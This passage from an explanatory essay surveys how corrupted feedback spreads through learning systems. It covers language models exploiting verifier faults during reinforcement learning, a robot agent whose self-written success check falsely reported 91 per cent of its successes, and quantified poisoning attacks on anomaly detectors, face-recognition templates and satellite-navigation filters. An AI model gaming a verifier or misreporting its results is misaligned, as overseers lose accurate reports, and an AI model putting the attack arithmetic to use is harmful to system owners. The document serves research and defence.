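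A further test fits the arithmetic better. When outputs with "python" passed only 80 per cent of the time, correct answers passed more often. The Qwen model first moved towards collapse, then began to recover after around step 100, as one would expect if the exploit first displaces ordinary errors and correct answers later displace the exploit. When the pass rate for outputs with "python" was 50 per cent, the model didn't exploit the fault at all.

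Egashira and colleagues halved a verifier's tolerance so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, apparently because it pushed the model steadily to one side of the truth. Initial error rates are therefore not enough to rank two verifiers when the one with fewer errors makes them all in the same direction.

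Wrongful rejections did much less harm. Even when the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

Using a perfect verifier on some training steps also helped. One step in ten was enough to make a plateau temporary, but preventing a collapse took every second step. In both cases the models usually kept using the trigger, because they learned to combine it with correct work. These results come from one arithmetic task with faults that the researchers inserted by hand. The pattern held in a 32-billion-parameter model and under two other training algorithms, but real verifiers have several overlapping faults that nobody has listed in advance.

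### Faults that nobody planted

Natural verifiers have produced the same kind of collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve any answer beginning with a stock phrase about reasoning. A model trained against it ended up using that phrase in 94.26 per cent of its outputs. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the judge approved.

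Whether a fault leads to this depends on whether the model comes across it and can repeat it. The original tests for MBPP, a collection of short programming problems, pass many wrong programs. This inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but didn't affect accuracy on separate problems, and the share of wrongly passed programs didn't grow over 800 steps. Presumably each mistake was too specific to its problem for the model to repeat it on others. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of damage depends on the error's structure, and the amount on its rate.

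The synthesis's explanation resolves many apparent contradictions in the literature, but the evidence behind it is narrower than the 58 papers suggest. Its distinction between random and systematic errors comes from a single controlled study by Egashira and colleagues. The synthesis sorts the other results by that distinction, so the papers don't amount to 58 independent confirmations. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

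### Blind spots grow as the errors get subtler

Companies have a financial reason to use imperfect verifiers. In a cascade, a cheap model (the student) answers every question, a stronger model (the verifier) checks the answers, and an expensive model replaces only those the verifier rejects. The operator can then train the student on the replacements so that fewer answers need replacing next time. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studied this arrangement on mathematics problems with known answers that the verifier could not see.

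The blind-spot rate β is the fraction of the student's wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If the student is wrong on a fraction q of questions, users receive an unflagged error on a fraction qβ of questions. For example, a student that errs on 20 per cent of questions, checked by a verifier with β = 0.5, gives users unflagged wrong answers on 10 per cent of questions, and the verifier counts each as a success.

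With GPT-4o mini as the verifier on grade-school problems, β rose from 0.12 for a student with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.55 for one with 14 billion, and levelled off among the largest. The better students' remaining mistakes were harder to spot, so a verifier's record with one model is a poor guide to its performance with the next. Users of a better student don't necessarily receive more errors, though, since q falls as β rises.

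A stronger verifier reduced β on harder problems from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.09. But one of the two strong verifiers rejected 46 per cent of answers when only 39 per cent were wrong, and each rejection triggers a call to the expensive model, which removes most of the saving that justified the cascade.

As the 7-billion-parameter student trained on the replacements, the true rate of wrong answers reaching users ranged between 14 and 32 per cent, while the rate estimated through the verifier stayed near 3 per cent. With longer training, the student collapsed. Rajput and colleagues attribute the damage to the training examples, which were the hardest ones and came in an unfamiliar style, rather than to the false positives, though the false positives did hide it. The run used a single random seed, but the gap between 3 and 32 per cent is probably too wide for the choice of seed to explain.

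To study a loop in which the student improves, Rajput and colleagues had to build an artificial one. The student is a small classifier, and its verifier approves every answer in one region of the inputs. At first, 33 per cent of delivered answers were wrong. Training on corrections alone lowered this to 25 per cent. When the student also trained on its own accepted answers, as in success-filtered learning, the rate fell only to 30 per cent, because wrong answers that the verifier had approved became training labels. With a perfect verifier, the rate fell to zero. Some remaining error with the flawed verifier follows almost directly from the experiment's design, but the extra error from training on accepted answers does not.

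### A robot that wrote its own check

Robots have no answer key for whether a banana is properly in a bowl. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that an automatic grasp check can miss whatever its sensors don't register, and that the learner may then reinforce the mistake and carry it out on hardware. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) reports an audit of hand-written checks for simulated robots, which found both false passes and missed successes. Repairing the checks changed the published success rates of existing systems.

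A well-documented case of a bad check reinforcing its own errors comes from *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models write control programs for robots and save what worked for later tasks. In one condition, the agent practises in simulation without instructions or an outside judge, so it has to build its own test of success. In one run, an agent driven by Claude Opus 5 wrote a test for whether an object had reached its place and calibrated it on 16 attempts. Nothing had moved in the three attempts that failed, so a test that only detected movement would have scored 16 out of 16.

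The test reported success in 699 later attempts, and 637 of those reports (91 per cent) were wrong. The program stopped as soon as the test reported success, so those 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object, and the agent lost practice that might have exposed the fault. The agent also recorded the test's result in its memory as a fact, which carried over to every later session. The model's parameters never changed, so the corrupted feedback spread entirely through saved notes and code.

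This run finished with a success rate of 4.6 per cent, while two others with the same set-up but without the faulty test reached 15.5 and 23.6 per cent. The test may not account for the whole gap, because there were only three runs and repeated runs in the benchmark often diverge, in one case by 20.9 points. The count of false successes is much firmer evidence than the difference in final scores.

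### When random rewards raised scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers surprising evidence on the other side. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, and rewarding incorrect answers raised it by about 24 points. Rewards based on the true answers raised it by 29.1 points.

Under the selection arithmetic, random rewards should have no effect, because every type of output passes at the same rate. The gain must therefore come from something other than the information in the reward, and *Spurious Rewards* proposes the update rule. To keep training stable, the rule stops changing a word's probability further once an update has moved it by more than a set proportion, say a fifth. A word with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1, but it can reach the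 lower limit of 0.72. For such words, the rule cuts short some of the random decreases and none of the increases, so the model does more of whatever it already favoured.

Reasoning in computer code helped this model. Nathan Lambert, one of Shao's co-authors, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that the share of answers it reasoned out in code rose from about 65 to over 90 per cent under spurious rewards, and that these answers were more often correct.

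Other researchers doubt that the training taught the model anything. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found little or even negative effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also argues that a mismatched question format had made the untrained Qwen model look worse than it was. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly criticized weak baselines in several papers of the time. The follow-up *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* supports these doubts with its finding that an irrelevant prompt alone raised the untrained Qwen model's score by 19.4 points.

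Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test questions. In results collected by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.60 per cent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of each, against 3.80 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation for its own experiments because none of its training datasets appear among the sources listed for the Qwen model. It argues that random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its choices. However, a dataset's absence from a published list is fairly weak evidence against contamination when a model can complete more than half of the test problems from partial text.

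In a more recent experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of the open model OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random text. The results differed sharply depending on whether the text came with a mathematics instruction, although the rewards were unrelated to correctness in either case. This suggests that random updates make a skill easier to use if the model already has it and something in the input triggers it.

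The mechanism is still disputed, but the competing accounts agree that the ability was already there. So the result is little reassurance to anyone with a faulty verifier. Random rewards do not favour any particular mistake, whereas the check that passed anything containing "python" did.

### What a reliable check can do

If false positives cause the trouble, self-training with a good verifier should avoid it. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) compared several rules for accepting solutions over five rounds of training. The model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, generated eight solutions to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems and trained on the ones the rule accepted. It began at 80.5 per cent accuracy on separate test problems.

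- With no check, accuracy rose briefly and then fell to 73.2 per cent.
- When the final answer had to be correct, it peaked at 86.6 per cent in the third round and slipped to 85.8.
- When a program also had to confirm the arithmetic and consistency of the steps, it climbed to 91.0 per cent.

Majority voting ended slightly below the answer check, at 85.1 per cent. The answer check used the true answers, but it passed solutions in which faulty steps happened to end in the right number. Whether such a solution is a false positive depends on what the developer wants the model to learn. The stricter rule rejected about 34 per cent of the solutions with correct answers. Zhang calls these lucky guesses, but some must have been sound reasoning, because the program relies on simple text matching. The stricter rule still produced the better training set from fewer examples.

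The gains under the strict rule shrank from 3.7 points in the first round to about 1.5 in each of the last three. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, found a similar slowdown with an exact verifier on the easier of two test sets. Qwen3-4B wrote short programs to transform text in the way a few examples showed, and an interpreter checked whether each program also worked on examples the model hadn't seen. Strozzi kept only the programs that passed, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts worked. The share of solved problems rose by 6.4 points in one round and 2.3 in the next on the easier set, and by 3.2 and then 3.9 on the harder set. Performance did not collapse in either case, and Strozzi found no sign that the gains compounded.

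The selection arithmetic suggests why the gains would taper off. The pass rate rises by Var(a)/ā. If the check is exact, it accepts every correct output and no wrong ones, so the increase equals 1 − ā, the share of outputs that are still wrong. Selection also has nothing to select on questions the model never answers correctly. In all four of Strozzi's training runs, the trained model solved more problems than the original when each had eight attempts, but the original solved more when each had 64.

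## Why does honest evidence often fail to correct the error later?

A language model can't learn from correct answers that it never produces. A system that acts on its beliefs has a similar problem, because it sees outcomes only for what it chose. A hiring program gets performance data only on the people it recommended. A lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. With this selective feedback, a system can keep an earlier error even if all the evidence it receives afterward is accurate.

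### Pólya's urn

The simplest model of this is an old one from probability theory. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each colour represents an option available to a learner, and each ball represents a recorded success. The learner picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the recorded successes. Suppose both options always work, so every draw adds an honest success to the record.

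If the urn holds n balls and a share x of them is red, the next draw adds a red ball with probability x. The expected share of red afterwards is

(nx + x)/(n + 1) = x.

The expected share therefore stays the same after one draw, and by the same argument after any number of draws. Suppose a faulty sensor or an attacker adds eight false red successes at the start. Red then has 9 of the 10 balls, and its expected share stays at 0.90 no matter how much honest evidence follows.

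In any single run, the share moves around at first and then settles at a random value. Pemantle (2007) remarks in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation before they accept that this value is random. From the one-to-one start, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After the eight false successes, the chance that red's final share is below one half is 1 in 512.

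The same eight balls do far less damage if they are added later. After 1,000 evenly split draws the urn holds 501 balls of each colour, and eight more red ones make 509 out of 1,010, or about 0.504. In a learner that never forgets, early corruption therefore does the most damage, because the false successes also affect which honest evidence the learner collects next. Dilution by later evidence does not fully explain the difference. If a system alternated between the two options regardless of its record, eight false successes followed by 1,000 honest trials would also leave it at 509 out of 1,010.

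Forgetting old data doesn't repair this. Suppose someone removes a random ball after each draw, so the urn always holds ten. The false balls disappear in time, but balls from the honest successes they made more likely take their place, and the expected share still doesn't change. Eventually one colour fills the urn. If the urn starts with nine red balls out of ten, that colour is red with 90% probability. Like Kloft and Laskov's detector with a fixed n, such a learner also stays easy to shift with new feedback.

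Evidence about the option not chosen does help, but it can correct the error very slowly. Pemantle describes a variant, Friedman's urn, in which each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Each colour's share eventually returns to one half, even with 1,000 balls of the drawn colour added for each ball of the other. Each halving of the expected error multiplies the number of draws needed by about 32 at a ratio of nine to one, and by about 10¹⁵⁰ at 1,000 to one.

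### Patrols that find crime where they look

Predictive policing programs use past crime records to decide where to send officers, and the crimes those officers discover then enter the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each district. An officer draws a ball each day to decide which district to visit. If the officer discovers a crime there, a ball of that district's colour is added to the urn. The model generously assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate. The goal is to send patrols in proportion to crime.

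If the two districts have equal crime rates, the process is Pólya's urn with some days on which nothing happens. The patrols settle at a random split that depends on the starting record, and the system never learns that the districts are alike. If the rates differ at all, the patrols end up entirely in the district with more crime. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, a proportionate split would send 52 per cent of patrols to the second district, but in the urn model all of them eventually go there.

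That result holds only in the limit of infinite time, and districts this similar approach it extremely slowly. If we ignore chance, the quieter district's record would have to grow about 3.5 billion times over before the busier district's share rose from 50 to 90 per cent. Larger differences between districts and shorter memories speed up the process. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations with drug-crime data from Oakland, California, deleting each ball with a probability of 1 per cent a day. The busiest district started with 609 recorded incidents against 379 in the next. Based on its estimated crime rate, it should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but its share converged to 100 per cent over 1,000 simulated days.

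Real systems also use crimes that residents report, which arrive wherever the officer happens to be. Let a and b be the two crime rates and w the weight of residents' reports in the record, with 1 − w for discoveries. Rearranging the equation of Ensign and colleagues, the long-run share x of patrols in the first district satisfies

x/(1 − x) = (a/b) · [w + (1 − w)x] / [w + (1 − w)(1 − x)].

With reports alone (w = 1), the equation gives the correct ratio a/b. With discoveries alone (w = 0), both sides contain x/(1 − x), so unless a equals b the only solutions are 0 and 1, which means a complete runaway. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports weaken the bias without removing it. With equal weights, however, the busiest Oakland district gets about 60 per cent of the patrols instead of 100, which is fairly close to the correct 56.7. Some evidence from outside the loop can evidently help a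 lot, provided it is accurate. The model assumes that residents report crime at its true rate and that police presence doesn't affect their reports, and Ensign and colleagues suspect that these assumptions make the result look better than it should.

One correction discounts incidents that officers found because the program had sent them there. With two districts, the system keeps each discovered incident with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to the other district. Suppose each daily visit to either district has a 10 per cent chance of a discovery, and an officer spends 90 of 100 days in the first district and 10 in the second. The officer finds about nine incidents in the first and one in the second. Keeping 10 per cent of the nine and 90 per cent of the one leaves an expected 0.9 from each, so recorded crime is again equal on average. Survey statisticians similarly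 give less weight to people they were more likely to select.

The filter works on the program's inputs, so a police force could use it without access to the code. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol, a commercial system, in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Without the filter, the allocations varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right split. With it, they fluctuated considerably around the right split.

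The filter corrects for where police patrol, but not for false records. If officers in one district record offences that never happened, the system will converge on the inflated rate. The filter also needs occasional patrols in every district, since an unpatrolled district produces no discoveries to reweight. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution may fail once discoveries and reports no longer reflect actual crime.

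Evidence from real cities is harder to interpret. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, cites a 2021 investigation which found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. A feedback loop could produce that pattern, but so could a biased starting record alone. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared three systems in simulations of Baltimore and found that bias grew over time in most scenarios. It usually grew faster under PredPol than under the other two, even though PredPol was generally fairer and more accurate on average. The study did not run the simulations for longer because the underlying distribution of crime also shifts over longer periods, and this concept drift would be hard to separate from the effect of feedback.

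### The hot stove effect

The urn records only successes. When options can also disappoint, the direction of the first error matters. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) uses the example of restaurants, where people go back to the ones they liked and avoid the ones they didn't. Someone who visits a good restaurant on a bad night may never go back and learn that it is good. If they visit a poor restaurant on a good night, they return, and the second meal will probably correct their impression.

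In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that any process that repeats successful actions is biased against options that at first look worse than they are. This bias is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

A learner can stay biased against an option even if it keeps trying it, when it tries it less after poor results. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. After a first average of +1, the ten further trials lower the expected average to 2/12, or about 0.17. After a first average of −1, the single further trial raises it only to −2/3, or about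 −0.67. Across all learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of them are below zero, although every payoff was genuine and the learners averaged correctly.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves a related result, using clinical trials as an example. If doctors test a treatment on more patients when it shows early promise, the average observed effect is lower than the true one. Denrell notes that the bias vanishes as the number of samples grows, but a learner that has stopped trying an option collects no more samples of it. A few false failures at the start can therefore make the learner abandon the best option permanently.

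By the same reasoning, false successes should be less dangerous if the learner counts failures and new trials give honest results, because the learner will try the bad option again and discover its mistake. But success-filtered learning often ignores failures. Suppose a bad option works 20 per cent of the time and a good one 60 per cent, and that eight false successes have given the bad option 9 of the 10 recorded successes. If the learner keeps success rates, the bad option's recorded rate falls to 60 per cent after about nine more trials. If it discards failures and chooses by share of successes, as in the urn, the bad option gains an average of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 new successes in the next round, and the good one only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The bad option gains three times as many honest successes because the learner tries it nine times as often. The good option catches up after roughly 130 rounds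 if we ignore chance, and later if it has an unlucky start.

Even a complete record of failures doesn't help if the false signal persists. In *SEAR*, a robot agent wrote itself a faulty test, which was no more likely to reveal the mistake on the last attempt than on the first. Repeated trials only make the learner more confident in a wrong estimate unless a different evaluator checks some of them.

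Denrell and March found that slower or less precise adaptation reduces the bias against good options, because the learner gives them more second chances, but it also makes the learner persist longer with bad ones. This trade-off is awkward when feedback is corrupted, because the learner needs to give more chances to options wrongly recorded as failures and fewer to those wrongly recorded as successes.

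### A general model of hidden feedback loops

The urn and the restaurant have a small number of options. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, tried to describe such loops for any system whose predictions enter its later training data, for example a program that estimates house prices and so influences what buyers pay. They write

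fₜ₊₁ = Dₜ(fₜ),

where fₜ is the probability distribution of the data at step t, and Dₜ covers everything that happens in the step, from drawing a training sample and fitting the model to users acting on its predictions.

They then examine the prediction errors, meaning the differences between the recorded values and the model's predictions. They prove that, under a condition on how the distribution of errors changes, it has two limiting modes. In a positive feedback loop the errors all shrink to zero, while in a negative one they spread out without bound. "Positive" here means self-reinforcing, not necessarily good. The errors vanish because the recorded values have become copies of the predictions, so the model can look perfect and still be wrong about the world.

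The experiments use linear regression on two artificial datasets of 2,000 items each. At each step the model predicts a value for one item. With probability p, which Veprikov and colleagues call usage, a value drawn at random around the prediction replaces the real one. A second parameter, s, sets the variance of that draw relative to the model's recent error, so a small s means users follow the predictions closely. Veprikov and colleagues retrained the model at intervals and ran each experiment ten times.

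The errors collapsed towards zero with p = 1 and s = 0, and spread with p = 1 and s = 3. With p = 0.1 and s = 0.9, their distribution hardly changed. A rough calculation explains all three results. If v₀ is the variance of the original errors and v is the current variance, retraining on the mixture gives a variance of about (1 − p)v₀ + psv. When p = 1, each round multiplies the variance by s. When p = 0.1 and s = 0.9, the variance settles at about 0.99v₀, because nine in ten of the values are still real. A steady supply of real data allows this third, stable outcome, which the theory also permits but the paper discusses less.

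The case of p = 1 and s = 0 is the closest to Pólya's urn. A linear regression fitted to its own exact predictions returns the same line, so it keeps whatever error it had when the feedback loop closed, even though the recorded error is zero from then on.

These experiments confirm that the mathematics describes simple simulated loops, but the operator of a real system can't use them to predict which mode will occur or how soon. Veprikov and colleagues acknowledge that real users don't follow predictions with a fixed probability, and that their runs were finite, with at most 1,400 steps in one design and 30,000 in the other. Applying the theorem would also require constructing a function that bounds the error distribution at every step, which they leave to future work. The simulations don't include data tampering either, so they don't show how far a deliberate attack could push such a loop.

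## How far can spoofed inputs move a system that accepts only what looks familiar?

We can calculate fairly exactly how far spoofed inputs can move one simple system, the anomaly detector that Kloft and Laskov analysed. The detector learns only from points inside a sphere of radius r around its running average. Suppose an attacker wants it to accept a harmful point A, well outside this sphere. The attacker sends harmless points just inside the edge, on the side nearest to A. Each one moves the average, and the sphere with it, slightly towards A, so the next can lie slightly further out.

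### The cost of moving the centre

Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by D, the distance the centre has moved towards A divided by the radius r. If A starts three radii from the centre, the detector will accept it once D reaches 2. They prove that the attacker does best by placing every point where the edge meets the line from the current centre to A.

In an average of m points, a new point at distance r moves the centre by r/m, so D grows by 1/m. A detector that starts with n points and keeps everything it later accepts has a growing m, and after i hostile points

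D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

If the detector instead keeps the size of its average fixed at n, every hostile point adds the same amount, and

D = i/n.

For a detector with n = 1,000, the attacker therefore needs roughly this many points:

| Displacement D | Detector keeps everything | Fixed window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
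| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

A long memory makes distant targets extremely hard to reach, because the number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with D. It makes targets close to the edge barely harder to reach. At D = 0.18, the attacker needs only 17 more points than against the fixed window.

A detector with a fixed window must also choose which old point to drop when it adds a new one. Dropping the oldest point or a random one gives the attacker the same steady progress on average. A more promising rule drops the stored point most similar to the new one, because hostile points should then mostly replace each other. Kloft and Laskov tested this rule in simulations with 100 stored points and 500 hostile ones. When the data had only a few dimensions, the centre moved about as slowly as in a detector that keeps everything. It moved faster as the number of dimensions grew, and with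 many dimensions, as web traffic and images usually have, the rule was less secure than a plain running average.

### An attacker with a limited share of the data

These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the data. Usually genuine users keep sending data as well, and their points pull the centre back. Let v be the attacker's share. A new point is hostile with probability v and moves D up by 1/n. Otherwise it is genuine, comes from around the original centre, and on average moves D down by D/n. The expected change per point is therefore

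[v − (1 − v)D]/n,

which falls to zero when D = v/(1 − v). Starting from zero, the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5 per cent of the data can move the centre by an average of 0.053 radii, one with 20 per cent by 0.25, and one with half the data by a full radius.

The window size n affects how soon the attacker reaches the limit, but not the limit itself. With n = 1,000 and an attacker who supplies 5 per cent of the data, the centre moves 90 per cent of the way to the limit within about 2,400 data points, hostile and genuine together. Single runs fluctuate around the average, but less with a large window. Kloft and Laskov checked the formula in ten simulated runs with a window of 100,000, and the centre followed the predicted curve.

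This result depends on the assumption that the detector keeps accepting every genuine point. But as the sphere moves towards A, genuine points on the far side begin to fall outside it. The detector rejects these points, which would pull the sphere back most strongly, and the genuine points it still accepts lie, on average, on the attacker's side. As in the urn models, the error affects which genuine points the system accepts.

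Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cutoff. If the detector rejects more than a share α of genuine points, it stops learning and returns to an earlier, safe state. Under this rule the expected displacement stays below

[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)].

The extra term in the numerator accounts for the one-sided selection of genuine points, and the factor 1 − α in the denominator accounts for the lost pull of the rejected points. With v = 5 per cent and α = 0.5 per cent, the limit is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than the 0.053 of the idealised case.

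To apply the cutoff, an operator needs a good estimate of how many genuine points the detector rejects. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back for, say, 24 hours, until there is enough for a confident estimate, before the detector learns from it. An attacker may also be able to trigger the cutoff on purpose, and so stop the detector from learning, by sending junk that the operator mistakes for rejected genuine data. Kloft and Laskov's analysis doesn't cover attacks that aim to cause false alarms.

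### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested this on 2,950 genuine requests to a web server, recorded at a German research institute, and 69 attacks from 20 classes. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, trained the detector on 1,000 genuine requests, and set the radius so that the detector rejected about one genuine request in a thousand.

The attacks lay very close to the edge, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii away. Setting v/(1 − v) equal to these distances gives the share of traffic an attacker would need, from 5.5 to 15.2 per cent. The researchers then simulated the attack that needed the largest share, at several traffic shares. It failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16, so the formula predicted the threshold very well in that case.

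An attacker would find it hard to sustain a 15 per cent share of the traffic on a busy site, but probably easy on a quiet one. When the attacker's share was not limited, the attacker could shift the detector with little difficulty. In a separate experiment with 250 stored requests and the rule that drops the most similar point, the attacker never had to replace more than 35 per cent of the stored requests, or fewer than 90. The distances were also so small that keeping every old request would hardly have helped on this traffic.

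These results come from one institute's traffic and a very simple detector. The simulated attacker also knew the detector's exact state and had to build hostile requests by joining pieces of genuine ones, which made them long and conspicuous. In other systems too, the attacker's share of the data can matter more than the length of the attack, and some systems let an attacker supply nearly all the new data for a while.

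### Face templates

A face-recognition lock is one of these systems, because whoever holds the device supplies the next image. At enrolment, a neural network turns several photographs of the owner into lists of numbers, which the lock stores as a template. The lock compares each new face with the template and opens if they are close enough. Many locks then add the accepted image to the template, since people age, grow beards and buy new glasses.

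*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) studies template poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a template. The attacker gets a series of intermediate images accepted, each a little closer to the attacker's own face. If the template absorbs enough of them, the lock opens for the attacker's ordinary face and keeps doing so, which is why the paper calls the result a backdoor.

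The researchers simulated the attack with photographs of 500 people from a research collection. They used 100 of these people to set the acceptance thresholds, divided the rest into attackers and victims, and drew 1,000 attacker-victim pairs at random. Each template started with ten images of the victim. The attacker had one other photograph of the victim and knew which recognition network and acceptance rule the lock used, but could not see the template. An attack counted as successful if the lock accepted at least half of the attacker's ordinary photographs.

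They compared three acceptance rules. One measures the distance from a new image to the average of the template, as in Kloft and Laskov's detector. Another measures the distance to the nearest stored image. The last is a one-class support vector machine, a standard method that fits a boundary around the stored images. Each rule either gave all stored images equal weight or gave more weight to recent ones. The ranges cover three recognition networks:

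| Acceptance rule | Weighting | After 1 injection | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to average | Equal | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Distance to average | Recent images count more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Distance to nearest image | Equal | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Distance to nearest image | Recent images count more | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Fitted boundary | Equal | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
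| Fitted boundary | Recent images count more | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

The attempts in these figures include failed injections, though the lock accepted about four in five of the images the attacker expected to pass.

The centroid bounds help explain the differences. If a template of ten images never discards an image, one injected image can move its average by at most 1/11 of the radius, three by about a quarter, and ten by about two thirds. The nearest-image rule has no average to slow the attacker down. Once the lock accepts and stores a single image near the edge, it will accept anything within a full radius of that image. Later genuine images can pull an average back, but under the nearest-image rule, only removing the injected image would undo its effect.

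Giving recent images more weight works rather like shortening the window, and it made the attack faster in nearly every case. With the fitted boundary, however, attack success after ten injections was lower with the extra weight than without it.

The simulation favoured the attacker in one respect, because the attacker supplied all the images used to update the template after enrolment. If the template is an average, an owner who unlocks a phone dozens of times a day would dilute the attack, unless the attacker made all ten injections in one sitting. The experiments also used existing photographs and did not test a commercial lock, which might have other checks against false faces.

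Attackers who didn't know the recognition network did much worse. When they prepared their images on a different network, about 15 per cent of attacks succeeded after ten injections, ranging from 5 to 30 per cent depending on the networks and the acceptance rule. The lock's threshold stopped most of these attackers, since in 85 per cent of pairs the lock accepted none of the prepared images. The few who got past the threshold usually succeeded, and in only 2 per cent of pairs the lock accepted some images but still kept the attacker out through the tenth injection.

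An owner would have had little reason to suspect anything, because the rates at which the lock rejected its owner and admitted other people hardly changed, apart from a small rise in wrong admissions under the fitted boundary. In earlier experiments by Biggio and colleagues, however, the lock rejected over 40 per cent of the owner's images after five injections and over 90 per cent after ten. Their template was smaller and discarded old images to make room for new ones, so the attacker's images gradually replaced the owner's. In the later experiments, the template kept the owner's images when it added the attacker's.

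Kloft and Laskov's cutoff doesn't suit this kind of lock, because it reacts when the system starts rejecting genuine data, and here the system goes on accepting the owner. A phone also has no separate collection of the owner's images on which to measure false rejections, as Lovisotto and colleagues point out. A fixed limit on how far the template may move would block legitimate changes too, because images of the owner with a moustache can cluster away from the rest. Lovisotto and colleagues instead propose checking whether successive updates keep moving the template in the same direction.

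The most direct safeguard is to require evidence that doesn't depend on the face. Microsoft's Windows Hello reportedly requires a PIN or password before it updates a template. Apple's Face ID could add a new image automatically after a successful login if the image quality was good enough. It could also add a rejected image if the user promptly entered the correct passcode. An attacker who knows only how to pass the face test can't supply the passcode, but many designers prefer automatic updates because the user doesn't have to do anything.

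### A filter that checks each position against its own prediction

Navigation systems have a similar loop, although they don't learn in the usual sense. A receiver for GPS or another satellite system calculates its position from the signals of at least four satellites. These signals are weak and their format is public, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. Cars and drones therefore rarely rely on a satellite position alone. They usually combine it with motion sensors in a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SSD*, describe how this works in drones:

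1. The filter predicts the new position from its previous estimate and the readings of the motion sensors.
2. It subtracts this prediction from the position that the satellite receiver reports. The gap is the innovation.
3. A test compares the innovation with the error the filter would normally expect. If the gap is too large, the filter discards the satellite position or gives it less weight.
4. Otherwise the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the satellite position. The new estimate becomes the basis for the next prediction.

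The filter is an estimator rather than a trained model, but it has the same acceptance loop as the mail filter. Each input it accepts changes its prediction, which it then uses to decide whether to accept the next input.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the motion sensors are perfect and the measurements contain no noise. Let e be the error that false positions have already built up in the estimate, g the largest innovation that passes the test, and K the fraction of the innovation by which the filter corrects itself. The attacker can place the next false position at most g beyond the current prediction. The filter accepts it and adds Kg to its error, so after i false positions

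e = iKg.

With K = 1/n and g = r, the estimate can drift at the same steady rate as in Kloft and Laskov's fixed window. If K is 0.1 and g is 3 metres, each position report can shift the estimate by 30 centimetres. At one report per second, the estimate would be 18 metres off after a minute, although no report differed from the prediction by more than the permitted 3 metres. A single jump of 18 metres would have failed the test.

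Real filters also estimate velocity and the errors of their own motion sensors. This can make spoofing more effective, because a steady false drift may change those estimates just as real movement or a sensor fault would. The filter's predictions then begin to follow the false positions, and the innovations shrink.

The values of K and g also depend on how sure the filter is of itself. Let P be the variance of the error in its prediction and R the variance of the error in the satellite position. In one dimension, the filter corrects itself by the fraction

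K = P/(P + R),

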